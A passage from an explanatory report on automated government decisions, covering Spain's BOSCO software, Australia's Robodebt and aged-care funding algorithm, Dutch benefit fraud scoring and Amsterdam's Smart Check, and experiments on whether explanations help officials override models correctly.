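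Test cases can catch that kind of slip, but only if someone runs them on the real program and one of them involves a widow with a low income. They cover only the situations somebody thought of. Six special circumstances, such as a disability or being a single parent, raise the income limit, and these alone give 64 combinations, without counting household size or type of pension. The ministry could solve much of this problem by letting anyone enter invented households into a copy of BOSCO. Civio could then have tested hundreds of cases involving widows in an afternoon, without seeing any code or personal data. The court's conclusion that only the code would suffice seems too strong, because the court compared the code only with a functional explanation. Open testing would probably have found both of these errors, though it might have missed rarer ones.

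A refusal that gave reasons would have helped Carmen most, but only if it covered every way to qualify for the discount. If it said only "You do not receive a qualifying pension", it would be true, but it might well persuade her to give up. She would also need to read "Income test: not carried out" to see that something was wrong. The ministry could send the reasons directly to her, so that the supplier would learn nothing about her finances.

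The same kind of letter would help a large family less. "We have not received your daughter's consent" is an accurate reason, but most parents would get the signature without realizing that the law did not require it. A rule trace would be enough for Carmen, but this family needs a proper statement of reasons that cites the legal basis for each requirement. Whoever drafted that statement would find that the consent requirement had no legal basis.

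The state was partly right that nobody needs the code to check a refusal. Carmen could show her pension statement to the consumer services, and they could confirm that she qualifies without knowing anything about BOSCO. But she would first have to suspect a mistake, and even if she won, BOSCO would still refuse the next widow who applied.

The ministry was in a much better position to detect errors. BOSCO's database contained applicants' incomes, so an official could have counted the people refused despite an income below the limit. A large number would have been a clear warning, even without explanations. Checking a sample of refusals by hand could also have revealed the problem. Finding the cause would then have required looking at the code, which the ministry's developers could do at any time. Outsiders needed access to the code largely because, as the court observed, Spain had no independent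 authority to check such programs for them.

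## Australia's home-care assessments: officials who cannot change the result

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used software to claim money back from people on benefits, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight, but the tax office's records showed annual income. The software divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the second half. The software would assign her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those for which she had truthfully reported none, and she would receive a demand for money she did not owe.

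The government relied on this calculation for years, although its flaw is obvious to anyone who has had casual work. When the figures did not match, officials used to ask employers for payroll records, but under Robodebt recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips several years old. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method might not be lawful. Tribunal members overturned individual debts, but the tribunal did not publish those decisions and the government did not appeal against them, so the method stayed in use. In July 2023 a Royal Commission (a formal public inquiry) into the scheme recommended that agencies which automate decisions offer a clear way to seek review, explain the process in plain language, and publish their business rules and algorithms. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. In October 2026 the Commonwealth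 Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the health department had complied with neither recommendation in its new home-care system, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

### From an interview to a level of funding

The system decides who receives Support at Home, a programme that since 1 November 2025 has paid for care and household help for older people who want to stay in their own homes. Its eight levels of funding run from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. An error of one level changes a person's funding by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year. This is far more than Spain's electricity discount, and a mistake is harder to undo, because back payment cannot make up for months when nobody helped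 a frail person wash.

Joan Hill, an invented applicant, is 84 and has Parkinson's disease. An assessor interviews her and enters her answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire about her physical, cognitive and psychosocial needs. If her answers indicate a need for further testing, the assessor adds one or more of 11 clinically validated tests, such as a mobility test or a depression scale. The assessor has to use judgement, because Joan may be having a good day or may play down how often she falls.

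An algorithm then turns the answers into a level of funding, or finds that Joan does not qualify for ongoing support. Internal papers in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690* (2026), a set of documents released under freedom-of-information law, describe three layers in the calculation:

- Joan's functional abilities, such as whether she can dress herself.
- How far the help she already has meets her needs.
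- "Compounding factors", which make her situation more complex than that of people with similar abilities and similar help.

A separate algorithm gives her a priority category, which affects how long she waits. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June 2026, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. Figures from earlier in the year showed that over 6,400 had died while waiting.

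The legal rules set out the first two layers of the funding calculation, but not the regression equations through which the compounding factors enter. An official at the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing pointed this out in an email in October 2025, adding that independent experts could examine the algorithm because "it is not a black box model". A year later the Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box". Both descriptions are defensible, because an expert who had the equations could follow them, but outsiders did not have them. A deep neural network, by contrast, would remain hard to understand even if the department published all of it.

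### Why assessors must accept the result

An assessment delegate, who has the legal power to approve care, formally decides on Joan's funding after the assessor has finished, so it may well look to Joan as if a professional made the decision. But the Aged Care Act requires delegates to follow the criteria in the Aged Care Rules, and the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing reads section 81-10 of those rules as allowing only the algorithm's level. If the algorithm gives Joan level 3, the assessor must recommend level 3 and the delegate must approve it, even if both think she needs level 5.

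The software has an override function, and users must enter a reason for each override. The department's November 2025 guidance restricts overrides to residential care and short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care. The department told assessment organisations that it would monitor overrides and raise improper ones with them when managing their contracts, though it promised to begin with a "supportive and educational approach". It made no exception for First Nations people and advised assessors to consider culturally appropriate tests instead. In its prepared answer to the question of whether the algorithm would allow for hardship or other extenuating circumstances, the department only described the three layers.

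A delegate who finds an error in the assessment can request a correction within 42 days of the decision. Joan can ask in writing for a review within 28 days of receiving her letter. About 800 people had asked for one by around April 2026, the Hindustan Times article reports. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in the financial year 2024–25, so if they kept up that pace, roughly one person in a hundred requested a review.

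This low rate is poor evidence that the other results were right. People often do not know why they received their score, and an appeal can be cumbersome and stressful. An ordinary review also might not help Joan if the assessor recorded everything correctly, because a reviewer who applied the same rules to the same answers would presumably arrive at level 3 again.

### The case for consistency

The government has a serious argument for binding its assessors. Assessments were inconsistent under the earlier arrangements, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *About aged care assessments*. If one assessor is generous and another strict, Joan's funding depends on which one she gets. Money for aged care is also limited. An assessor meets Joan but not the 106,000 people in the queue, so the assessor has good reason to give Joan the benefit of the doubt. If all assessors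 did this, everyone would wait longer. A formula avoids this problem, and families can't get more funding from it by arguing well.

However, the formula makes only the last step consistent. Two assessors may still record Joan's memory or balance differently, and the algorithm may then give her different levels. Each of the 11 tests also has its own error rate, and the errors compound when the tool combines them. The quality of the assessors therefore matters as much as before, but the Ombudsman found that the department had not checked whether all of them had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, which summarises a Guardian report.

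Consistent results can still be wrong. When assessors asked how they could know the algorithm would give the correct outcome, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's prepared answer was that it was based on data from over 22,000 assessments. The data came from a three-month trial that began in April 2023. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed them for the department, mainly as a basis for a system that would work alongside human funding decisions. Its review did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. The consultants thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it affect funding, and they urged the department not to rely on their opinion alone. They also noted that assessors had used the cognitive tests very little in the first half of the trial.

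The department has since used the 2024–25 assessments to help adjust the algorithm. But even very many assessments cannot show by themselves whether a level of funding is enough to keep someone safe at home. Researchers would have to follow people over time and compare the services they received with how they fared, and the Hindustan Times article finds no public evidence that anyone has done this. Instead, experts estimated from the answers how much support a person would need. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm.

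### What the Ombudsman found

In a report published on 26 October 2026, the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, concluded that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. He wrote that the department might still not "understand key components of the legal framework it created", as quoted in Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. In his view, a reasonable person would lack confidence that the system was fair and consistent, even though consistency is its main justification.

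He also found that public information did not adequately explain how an assessor's answers lead to a result. The department had given the impression that it had tested and consulted on the current tool, but the trials and consultations had concerned earlier versions and earlier legislation. It had also made too little use of complaints to detect faults, according to SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026). One complaint came from a family facing a wait of ten to eleven months for their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease and considerable needs. An agency that collected such cases could see whether the priority algorithm was underestimating diseases that get worse quickly, though a single case proves little.

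Anderson made ten recommendations. The one that would affect assessments most directly was to change the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. He also called for a thorough review of the legislation and the rules behind the algorithm, clearer information about how to challenge a decision, and stronger audits.

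The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were correct, or how often people received a wrong one. Complaints cannot show this either, because people who receive too much funding have no reason to complain. It is therefore unclear whether the algorithm gives too little on average, as many of its critics believe. The finding about override holds either way, because an assessor who recognises a wrong result cannot correct it, however rare such results are.

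### The government's response

On 6 October, shortly before the report came out, the department published information about how the algorithm sets the level of funding. According to EconoTimes, Anderson welcomed this but left open whether specialists outside the department could use it to recalculate a person's level. That is a sensible test, because an expert who can enter Joan's answers into the published formula and get level 3 can also run invented cases through it, which Civio could not do with BOSCO. Joan would need the same information about the priority algorithm to find out why she has to wait.

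The government also promised a new review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. UA.News dates the announcement to July and describes a procedure in which assessors can refer wrong results to the department, while SocialMag dates it to 16 October, so there may have been two announcements. Anderson doubted that the referral procedure would be enough. When he recommended a power to override, the department only noted the recommendation and pointed to its narrower process for complex cases. An assessor with that power could settle Joan's case at once, whereas a referral would make her wait for a decision by someone who has never met her.

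The government has announced an independent review of how the system sets funding levels and priorities. It intends to publish the report and table it in Parliament in the first half of 2027. The review could provide the clinical evidence that the Ombudsman's investigation did not, if it compares results with people's needs as well as examining the rules.

At the end of November, Yesil (2026) reported in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* that a Senate committee had made 19 recommendations in an interim report on Support at Home, including an immediate change in the law to allow override at the point of assessment. The committee's chair, a Greens senator, and the opposition's aged-care spokeswoman both criticised the present system, so the demand has support from more than one party. According to HeadTopics, the government's defence focused on money. The aged-care minister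 said that Labor had effectively doubled the aged-care budget, and blamed the underspending on providers' limited capacity.

The dispute will probably spread beyond aged care. The National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, is moving towards computer-guided tools that would generate a person's budget after their needs are assessed, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*.

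### Explanation without override, and override without explanation

Suppose Joan's daughter helps her every morning and evening, so the algorithm treats most of Joan's needs as met. The assessor knows the daughter is about to start a full-time job in another city and thinks Joan needs level 5, but the algorithm gives level 3.

If the assessor could see an explanation but not override the result, she might read, "Daily help from daughter; level reduced from 5 to 3." If she had filled in the form wrongly, such as by entering help that has already ended, she could have the entry corrected, and Joan would get level 5 without an override. The explanation would also give Joan something specific to write in her request for a review. But if the answers are accurate and the tool has no way to account for help that is about to end, the assessor can only tell Joan why she will receive too little care.

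A ban on overrides might even tempt an assessor to falsify the record. If she knows that recording the daughter's help would place Joan two levels lower, she could write that the daughter gives none. Joan would get the right funding, but the algorithm would appear to the department to work perfectly. This is conjecture, but it suggests that a ban may hide professional judgement in the answers rather than remove it. Letting assessors override the result openly, with a written reason, would at least leave an honest record.

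If the assessor could override the result but had no explanation of it, she could still help Joan, because she does not need to understand regression equations to see that level 3 will not pay for help every morning and evening. But she could not tell whether the algorithm left out the daughter's move or gave too little weight to Parkinson's disease, and she might raise the level for something it had already counted. The next applicant whose carer is leaving would get the same low result and depend on another assessor noticing it.

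Overrides can still help the department find the fault. If assessors raised the level in most cases where a carer was about to leave, a count of their written reasons would show where the algorithm fails. Developers would need the equations only to fix it. The department has said that it monitors the algorithm's results and welcomes feedback, but the results show only the levels people received, not the levels their assessors thought were right. By forbidding overrides, the department gave up the simplest way to collect the assessors' judgments.

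A power to override would bring back some of the inconsistency that the government wanted to remove, and researchers have tested in experiments whether officials use such powers in the right cases. The department could limit the inconsistency by requiring a second delegate to approve each increase and by comparing how often different assessors ask for one. Anderson's proposal would allow overrides only when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. This would not restrict a generous assessor much, because more help is nearly always in an older person's interests.

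## The Netherlands: fraud scores without reasons, then an explainable model

Australia's assessors may recognise a wrong result but cannot change it. The problem for Dutch tax officials who reviewed suspicious childcare benefit claims was that they could not see why the software had selected each claim. The tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the Dutch government resigned over the affair in 2021. Amsterdam, which was developing its own software to check welfare applications at the time, chose a model whose scores people could understand. It tested the model on real applicants in 2023 and abandoned it the same year.

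### A risk score for childcare claims

Childcare benefit covers part of what parents pay for formal childcare. About 583,000 households received it in 2020, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). The tax authority pays the benefit in advance, before checking the claim, and later reclaims anything it should not have paid.

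In 2013, the Dutch tax administration introduced a "risk classification model" to choose which benefit claims its staff should check. The model scored each claimant from 0 to 1 on the supposed probability that their claim was wrong or fraudulent, according to Eychenne's *In the Netherlands, a Discriminatory Algorithm has Impoverished Thousands of Families*. An official then reviewed the high-scoring claims by hand, so these decisions were not automated.

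Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model used Dutch citizenship as an input and gave higher scores to applicants without it. The model also adjusted itself as it processed more cases, which can reinforce a bias. If it sends more foreigners' claims for review, officials will find more mistakes in them simply because they check more of them, and the model may then raise foreigners' scores further. Checking some claims at random would show whether foreigners made more mistakes.

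Parents who asked what they had done wrong got no answer, partly because officials had no access to the information behind a score, according to *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*, a summary by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. Eychenne reports that in 2014 the tax authority asked Leigh-Anne Jansen and her husband to prove that they had spent the benefit on childcare. They sent the details, and the authority asked for more documents without specifying which. Then it stopped the payments and demanded that they repay thousands of euros for several years of benefits.

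### The model's share of the blame

Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. Drawing on *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary inquiry's December 2020 report, it says a missing signature or a late payment of the parents' own contribution could force a family to repay large sums at once. The tax authority also had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money to cover its cost, which gave it a reason to claim money back whether or not an accusation was right.

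These rules applied whether or not software had selected the claim. If officials had drawn claims by lot, a mother whose contract lacked a signature would still have faced the same demand. But the model exposed some parents to the rules more often than others.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the tax authority used nationality both in the model and in its search for organised fraud, and judged both uses discriminatory. Nationality had some relevance to the benefit, since foreigners qualify only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully, but the regulator held that the model could have worked with less intrusive data. It later fined the tax authority €2.75 million, according to the trade publication Nextens. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that most of the nearly 35,000 wrongly accused parents were migrants or the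 children of migrants, but one cannot tell from that total how many of them the model had selected.

An official who saw "not a Dutch citizen" among the reasons for a score would have known immediately that nationality affected it, but outsiders took years to establish this. After a tip in April 2017, the regulator asked the tax authority, which replied that it did not use nationality to select claims for extra checks. In April 2019 the head of its benefits department admitted that the authority's answers had been wrong or incomplete. The regulator demanded documents, questioned staff and inspected the computer systems, and published its findings in July 2020. Even if officials had known earlier, they might not have objected, since some of them looked up claimants' nationality themselves when they suspected organised fraud.

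If the Jansens had been able to understand their score, they would have known why the tax authority picked them, but not what they had failed to prove. They needed a statement of reasons to know that, and an official who stops a benefit should be able to write one from the file, whatever the model did. The opaque model is therefore a poor excuse for the tax authority's failure to give them reasons. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, a case study of a fraud model in a large Dutch city, similarly argues that explainability should be a property of the whole decision-making system, including the institution that uses the model.

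### How Smart Check calculated a score

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators. The investigators may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit her home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, the Pulitzer Center reports. In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a model that would replace the caseworker's initial check. The city hoped the model would flag fewer people and that a larger share of those flagged would turn out to have made mistakes.

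Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up one curve for each input. The curve for assets, say, has the amount in euros along the bottom and the number of points it adds to the score up the side. Anyone can look up an applicant's value on each curve and add the points. The method can also include a few pairs of inputs whose combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, and people can read each pair from a two-way table. With 15 inputs, as in Smart Check, the calculation is:

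*s* = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*₁₅(*x*₁₅) + terms for a few pairs

Here *b* is a starting value, *x*₁ to *x*₁₅ are the applicant's details, and *f*₁ to *f*₁₅ are the curves. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)) converts the total, *s*, into a risk score between 0 and 1.

The program works out the curves from past cases. It starts with flat lines, corrects each curve slightly in turn to reduce its errors, and repeats the round many times. Programmers call this boosting. Each correction involves a single input, so the curves stay separate and readable.

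Nadia Visser, an invented applicant, has three addresses on file and has received welfare once before. With invented curves, her calculation might look like this:

- Starting value: +0.10
- Three addresses: +0.35
- Earlier welfare: +0.25
- Assets of €1,200: −0.20
- Low income together with several addresses: +0.05
- All other inputs: 0

The total is 0.55, which gives a risk score of 0.63. Smart Check flagged every application above 0.56, so Nadia's would go to the investigators. If she had only one address, which contributes −0.10, and the pair added nothing, her total would be 0.05 and her score 0.51, so Smart Check would not flag her application.

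These points are the actual calculation, but they do not explain why people with several addresses made mistakes more often, and they are not evidence that Nadia made one.

A readable model of this kind seems to lose little accuracy. Räz (2025) found in *Transparent and Fair Profiling in Employment Services* that explainable boosting machines predicted long-term unemployment among Swiss jobseekers nearly as well as the best black-box models.

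Smart Check's inputs included earlier benefits, income, assets, housing situation and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes.

According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, staff could find out which data had led to a flag. An enforcement officer first checked whether the application needed investigating. If it did, a colleague investigated, and someone from the income department made the decision. The city also trained its staff to use the model's output and wrote instructions to prevent automation bias.

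The description does not specify whether officers saw the points for each input, as in Nadia's list, or only which data had mattered. The points would be more useful, because an officer who saw that the addresses had pushed Nadia over the limit could check whether she had simply moved house twice and, if so, drop the case.

### The clients' objections

Amsterdam also consulted its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. At the end of 2021, the developers explained to the council what data the model used and how they had tested it for bias. In March 2022, the council advised the city to stop.

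It had three objections, according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research website. It considered using birth year as a risk factor discriminatory. It found using so much personal data disproportionate when few applications were irregular; in its letter, it put the share of fraudulent ones at about 3 per cent. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

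The city removed age from the model and reduced the number of inputs, but continued with the project. The council could object to birth year without the curves, because the developers had told it what the inputs were, and they could have done the same with an opaque model. Readable curves were also no help in answering the complaint that the city should not search people's data for so little gain. That was a political question, yet elected members of the city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials planned to start the pilot.

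### Bias before and after reweighting

The city trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations, so the model could have picked up the prejudices of the people who had chosen whom to investigate. Whether it treated groups equally depends on how one counts its mistakes. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by investigative journalists, gives these figures for the first version:

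| | Dutch applicants | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Three of the measures were worse for foreigners. But a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake, so by that measure the model was biased against the Dutch.

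The city decided that the model should wrongly flag the same share of all applicants in each group, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This meant accepting unequal risks for applicants who did not need investigating. In these figures, they made up about 53 per cent of Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of the others. If the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of each group, it would meet the city's standard, but an applicant who did not need investigating would have a 19 per cent chance of being flagged if she was Dutch and a 25 per cent chance if she was not.

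The city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, Smart Check was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

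The developers then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved an investigation, they gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to the others. They did the reverse among cases that had not deserved one. The new version therefore learned a weaker link between faulty applications and details that were more common among non-Western applicants.

The gap by nationality almost disappeared. In the city's internal tests, the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved scrutiny. However, Lighthouse Reports found that the groups now differed more in the share of flags that were mistaken, and that full-time parents were at a greater disadvantage than before. The city had not checked for bias against parents.

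### The live pilot

In the 2023 pilot, Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications. It was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than foreigners, whereas the first version had wrongly flagged foreigners more often. According to Lighthouse Reports, the pilot led to more investigations than before, and those investigations were hardly more likely to find a faulty application.

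openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account, in which the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. It is hard to decide between these accounts, partly because it is unclear what the pilot compared the model with. Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed the same applications, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. In that case, any comparison must rely on caseworkers' results from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

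The model probably flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases had deserved an investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people. Raising the limit above 0.56 would have reduced the number of flags, but it would not explain why the bias had reversed.

Chance may have contributed to that. Suppose that equal numbers of men and women applied and that Smart Check wrongly flagged 110 women and 90 men, a gap of 22 per cent. A model that treated the sexes equally would still produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about once in six such pilots. More testing could have settled the matter, and the project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another 12 months. But the tests would have involved real applicants, and he conceded that the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate.

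In early November 2023 Hans de Zwart, a researcher who had advised the city on the project, recommended ending it. He argued that it risked automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month the alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

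### Explaining one score and counting errors

Suppose Smart Check wrongly flagged Nadia. Her list of points is accurate but omits her sex, and nobody could tell from even a thousand such lists that the model wrongly flags women more often than men. To find that out, someone has to investigate the flagged applications and count the mistaken flags in each group. The city needed data on sex and nationality to do this, though it had deliberately kept both out of the model.

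This kind of test works equally well on a model nobody can interpret. Lighthouse Reports wrote tests for Smart Check, and the city ran them on its own data and returned only the totals, so the journalists could measure bias without seeing anyone's file. The tax authority could also have compared error rates for its childcare model this way, but the result would have depended on what its officials counted as an error. If they treated a missing signature as fraud, many innocent parents would have counted as correctly flagged.

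Counts also do not identify the cause of a bias. They might have shown that the childcare model wrongly selected foreigners more often, but not that it used citizenship as an input. A list of inputs would have been enough to show that. Smart Check's curves would have helped its developers with biases that are harder to trace because no single input reveals them. For instance, if having received welfare before added many points to a person's score, and more women than men had received it, that curve might explain much of the gap between women and men. The developers would still have had to decide whether to remove the input, and the reweighting had already shown that a correction for one group can make things worse for another.

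After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, even though its own tests had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Amsterdam can't inspect how a caseworker weighs each factor, as it could with Smart Check's curves, but it can count caseworkers' errors by group, as it did for the model. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but by June 2025 had postponed it several times, according to the Pulitzer Center.

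## Whether explanations help officials catch errors: field and survey experiments

Amsterdam's enforcement officers could find out which data had led Smart Check to flag an applicant. To learn whether such information helps officials drop mistaken cases, an authority would have to give it to some officials, withhold it from others, and later check who was right. Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, ran such a trial at a public employment service in the European Union. Counsellors who saw explanations made worse decisions on cases the model rated high risk.

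### The employment counsellors

When someone registers as unemployed there, a counsellor assesses the risk that she will still be out of work a year later. From October 2019 to June 2020, counsellors at six job centres used a model to help with this, which rated each client's risk as low, medium or high. The researchers randomly chose three of the centres to receive explanations. The 79 counsellors at those centres saw the rating, the score behind it and the six factors that contributed most to it. The 77 counsellors at the other centres saw only the rating and the score. All the counsellors could replace the model's rating with their own, and they then stated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. In December 2021 the researchers collected data on which clients had stayed unemployed.

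The six factors came from SHAP, a popular method of feature attribution. SHAP calculates how much adding an input changes the model's result, averaged over all the combinations of other inputs it could be added to. Ana Duarte, an invented client, is 58 and has a college degree. Suppose the average predicted risk is 40 per cent, and it would be 46 per cent for someone with her degree, 60 per cent for someone of her age, and 70 per cent for someone with both. The degree adds 6 points on its own and 10 points on top of her age, so SHAP assigns it the average, 8 points. Her age gets 22 points, the average of 20 and 24. Together they account for the 30-point difference between the average risk and Ana's.

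A list of this kind can mislead even if the arithmetic is right. In an earlier paper on the same trial, *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) note that a factor's value shrinks when the model also uses factors that overlap with it. For instance, the employment service's data included both a client's age and her age group. The list might split the value for Ana's age between the two and so rank both below her degree.

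The researchers expected problems where an explanation contradicted counsellors' existing beliefs. To find such a conflict, they looked at the centres without explanations. The model tended to rate college-educated people as higher risk, while counsellors tended to lower their ratings, presumably because they thought graduates find work easily.

The main results cover 5,728 cases that the model rated as high risk. At the same risk score, counsellors with explanations were 3.5 percentage points less accurate than counsellors without them when college education was not among the top six factors. When college education was among the top six, the gap was 10.4 points larger, at about 14 points.

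Most of the extra damage came from overrides, which generally did badly in this trial. Without explanations, and with education outside the top six factors, ratings that counsellors changed were 43 points less likely to be right than ratings they kept. This is partly expected, since most departures from a model that is usually right will be wrong. But without explanations, overrides were right about 27 points more often when education was among the top factors, which suggests counsellors knew something useful about which graduates would find work. Explanations made these overrides right about 19 points less often. The counsellors' belief about graduates was therefore more than a prejudice for the model to correct, and they seem to have used it better when explanations did not draw their attention to it.

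Wan and colleagues attribute the result to attention. A short list makes a disputed factor stand out, and a counsellor focused on disagreeing with it may overlook the others. Ana's list might contain her age, her degree and her departure from her last job by mutual agreement, all of which were associated with a higher predicted risk. A counsellor who finds it absurd to count a degree against her might lower the rating to medium without thinking much about how hard it is to find a job at 58.

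This is plausible, but the trial did not measure what counsellors paid attention to. They may instead have lost trust in a model that seemed to penalise education. The design of the list may also have contributed. For a high rating, it contained only factors that raised the risk, so counsellors could not see which factors had lowered it.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The researchers assigned explanations to whole job centres, three with and three without, so the comparison is small however many clients the centres had. If counsellors at one centre judged graduates badly for some unrelated reason, the researchers could wrongly attribute those errors to the explanations. They mention no adjustment for this in the published analysis. The trial also continued into the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, when experience of who finds work may have been a poor guide. Wan and colleagues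 accept that the same kind of conflict could improve decisions elsewhere, if officials have information that the model lacks.

Explanations also affected how sure counsellors felt. In the earlier paper, Wan and colleagues compared cases in which at least four of the six factors were ones that counsellors generally relied on with cases in which none were. Showing the explanation raised confidence by 0.28 points more in the first group. The researchers call this extra confidence unwarranted, but they did not check it against the outcomes, and a counsellor whose experience agrees with the model may have good reason to feel surer. However, she might feel just as sure if both were wrong, and she could not easily find out because counsellors received no feedback on the accuracy of their assessments.

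### Overriding more often and overriding better

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, examined separately whether explanations change how often people override the software and whether they help people override it in the right cases. The study, led from the University of Texas at Austin, involved 600 members of the public, who each read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person described was a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same recommendations from an AI system, 8 of which were right. The 6 wrong ones all followed stereotypes by classifying female professors as teachers or male teachers as professors.

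One group saw no explanation. A second group saw the biographies with job-related words highlighted, such as "faculty" or "kindergarten". A third group saw them with words that predict gender highlighted, such as "husband", "wife" or "dance". The researchers had trained two simple models that actually relied on these words, and picked biographies on which both agreed.

Participants were right 59.5% of the time without explanations, 56.9% with explanations showing job-related words and 58.0% with explanations showing gendered words. These differences are not significant. Accepting every recommendation would have given a score of 57.1%, so participants' accuracy was close to the software's with or without an explanation.

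The explanations changed how often participants overrode the system's recommendations. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, the university's own summary by Gallaga, reports that participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when the highlighted words concerned gender. Participants who thought the system least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% for those who thought it fairest. But the additional overrides affected correct and incorrect recommendations about equally.

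Explanations with gendered words nevertheless made the results more equal. Without explanations, participants mistook 41% of female professors for teachers, but only 22% of male ones. Gendered words reduced this 19-point gap to about 10 points, because participants misclassified fewer women and somewhat more men. Job-related words widened the gap, apparently because they made stereotyped recommendations look well founded. An authority that looked only at the gap might conclude that its staff had learned to catch the software's mistakes, when they had mostly replaced some mistakes with others.

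Dutch tax officials might well have overridden more childcare scores if they had seen citizenship listed among the factors, but the Texas experiment gives little reason to think they would have identified which parents were innocent.

Simple arithmetic shows why picking the right cases matters so much. Let *c* be the share of cases in which the software is right, *d* the share of its right results that officials override, and *k* the share of its wrong results that they override. Where there are only two possible results, the final accuracy is

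*c*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *c*)*k*

Officials' overrides raise accuracy above *c*, the software's own accuracy, only if *k*/*d* is greater than *c*/(1 − *c*), where *k* is the share of wrong recommendations they override and *d* is the share of right ones they override. In the Texas experiment the software was right in 8 cases out of 14, so participants had to override wrong recommendations at more than 1.33 times the rate at which they overrode right ones. If software is right in 95 cases out of 100, the ratio has to be more than 19. An official who catches 4 of the 5 errors but also overturns 5 of the 95 right results reduces the number of correct decisions from 95 to 94. She may still have done some good if the errors she caught were worse than the ones she made, for instance if she stopped four families from losing their homes and wrongly granted five parking permits. But the more accurate the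 software is, the harder it is for any explanation to help officials improve on it overall.

The participants were not officials, and they had only a few lines of text to help them spot a mistake. The researchers had also removed the easiest biographies. Explanations might be more useful to someone with a case file and years of practice, though the employment counsellors had a client and professional experience and did no better.

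*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports slightly better results with a different kind of explanation. In its parole experiment, explanations that drew attention to racial bias in the software's recommendations slightly improved participants' decisions but had no significant effect on automation bias. The improvement is at least consistent with the idea that people need to know where the software tends to go wrong, which a list of highlighted words does not show.

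### Explanations with different uses

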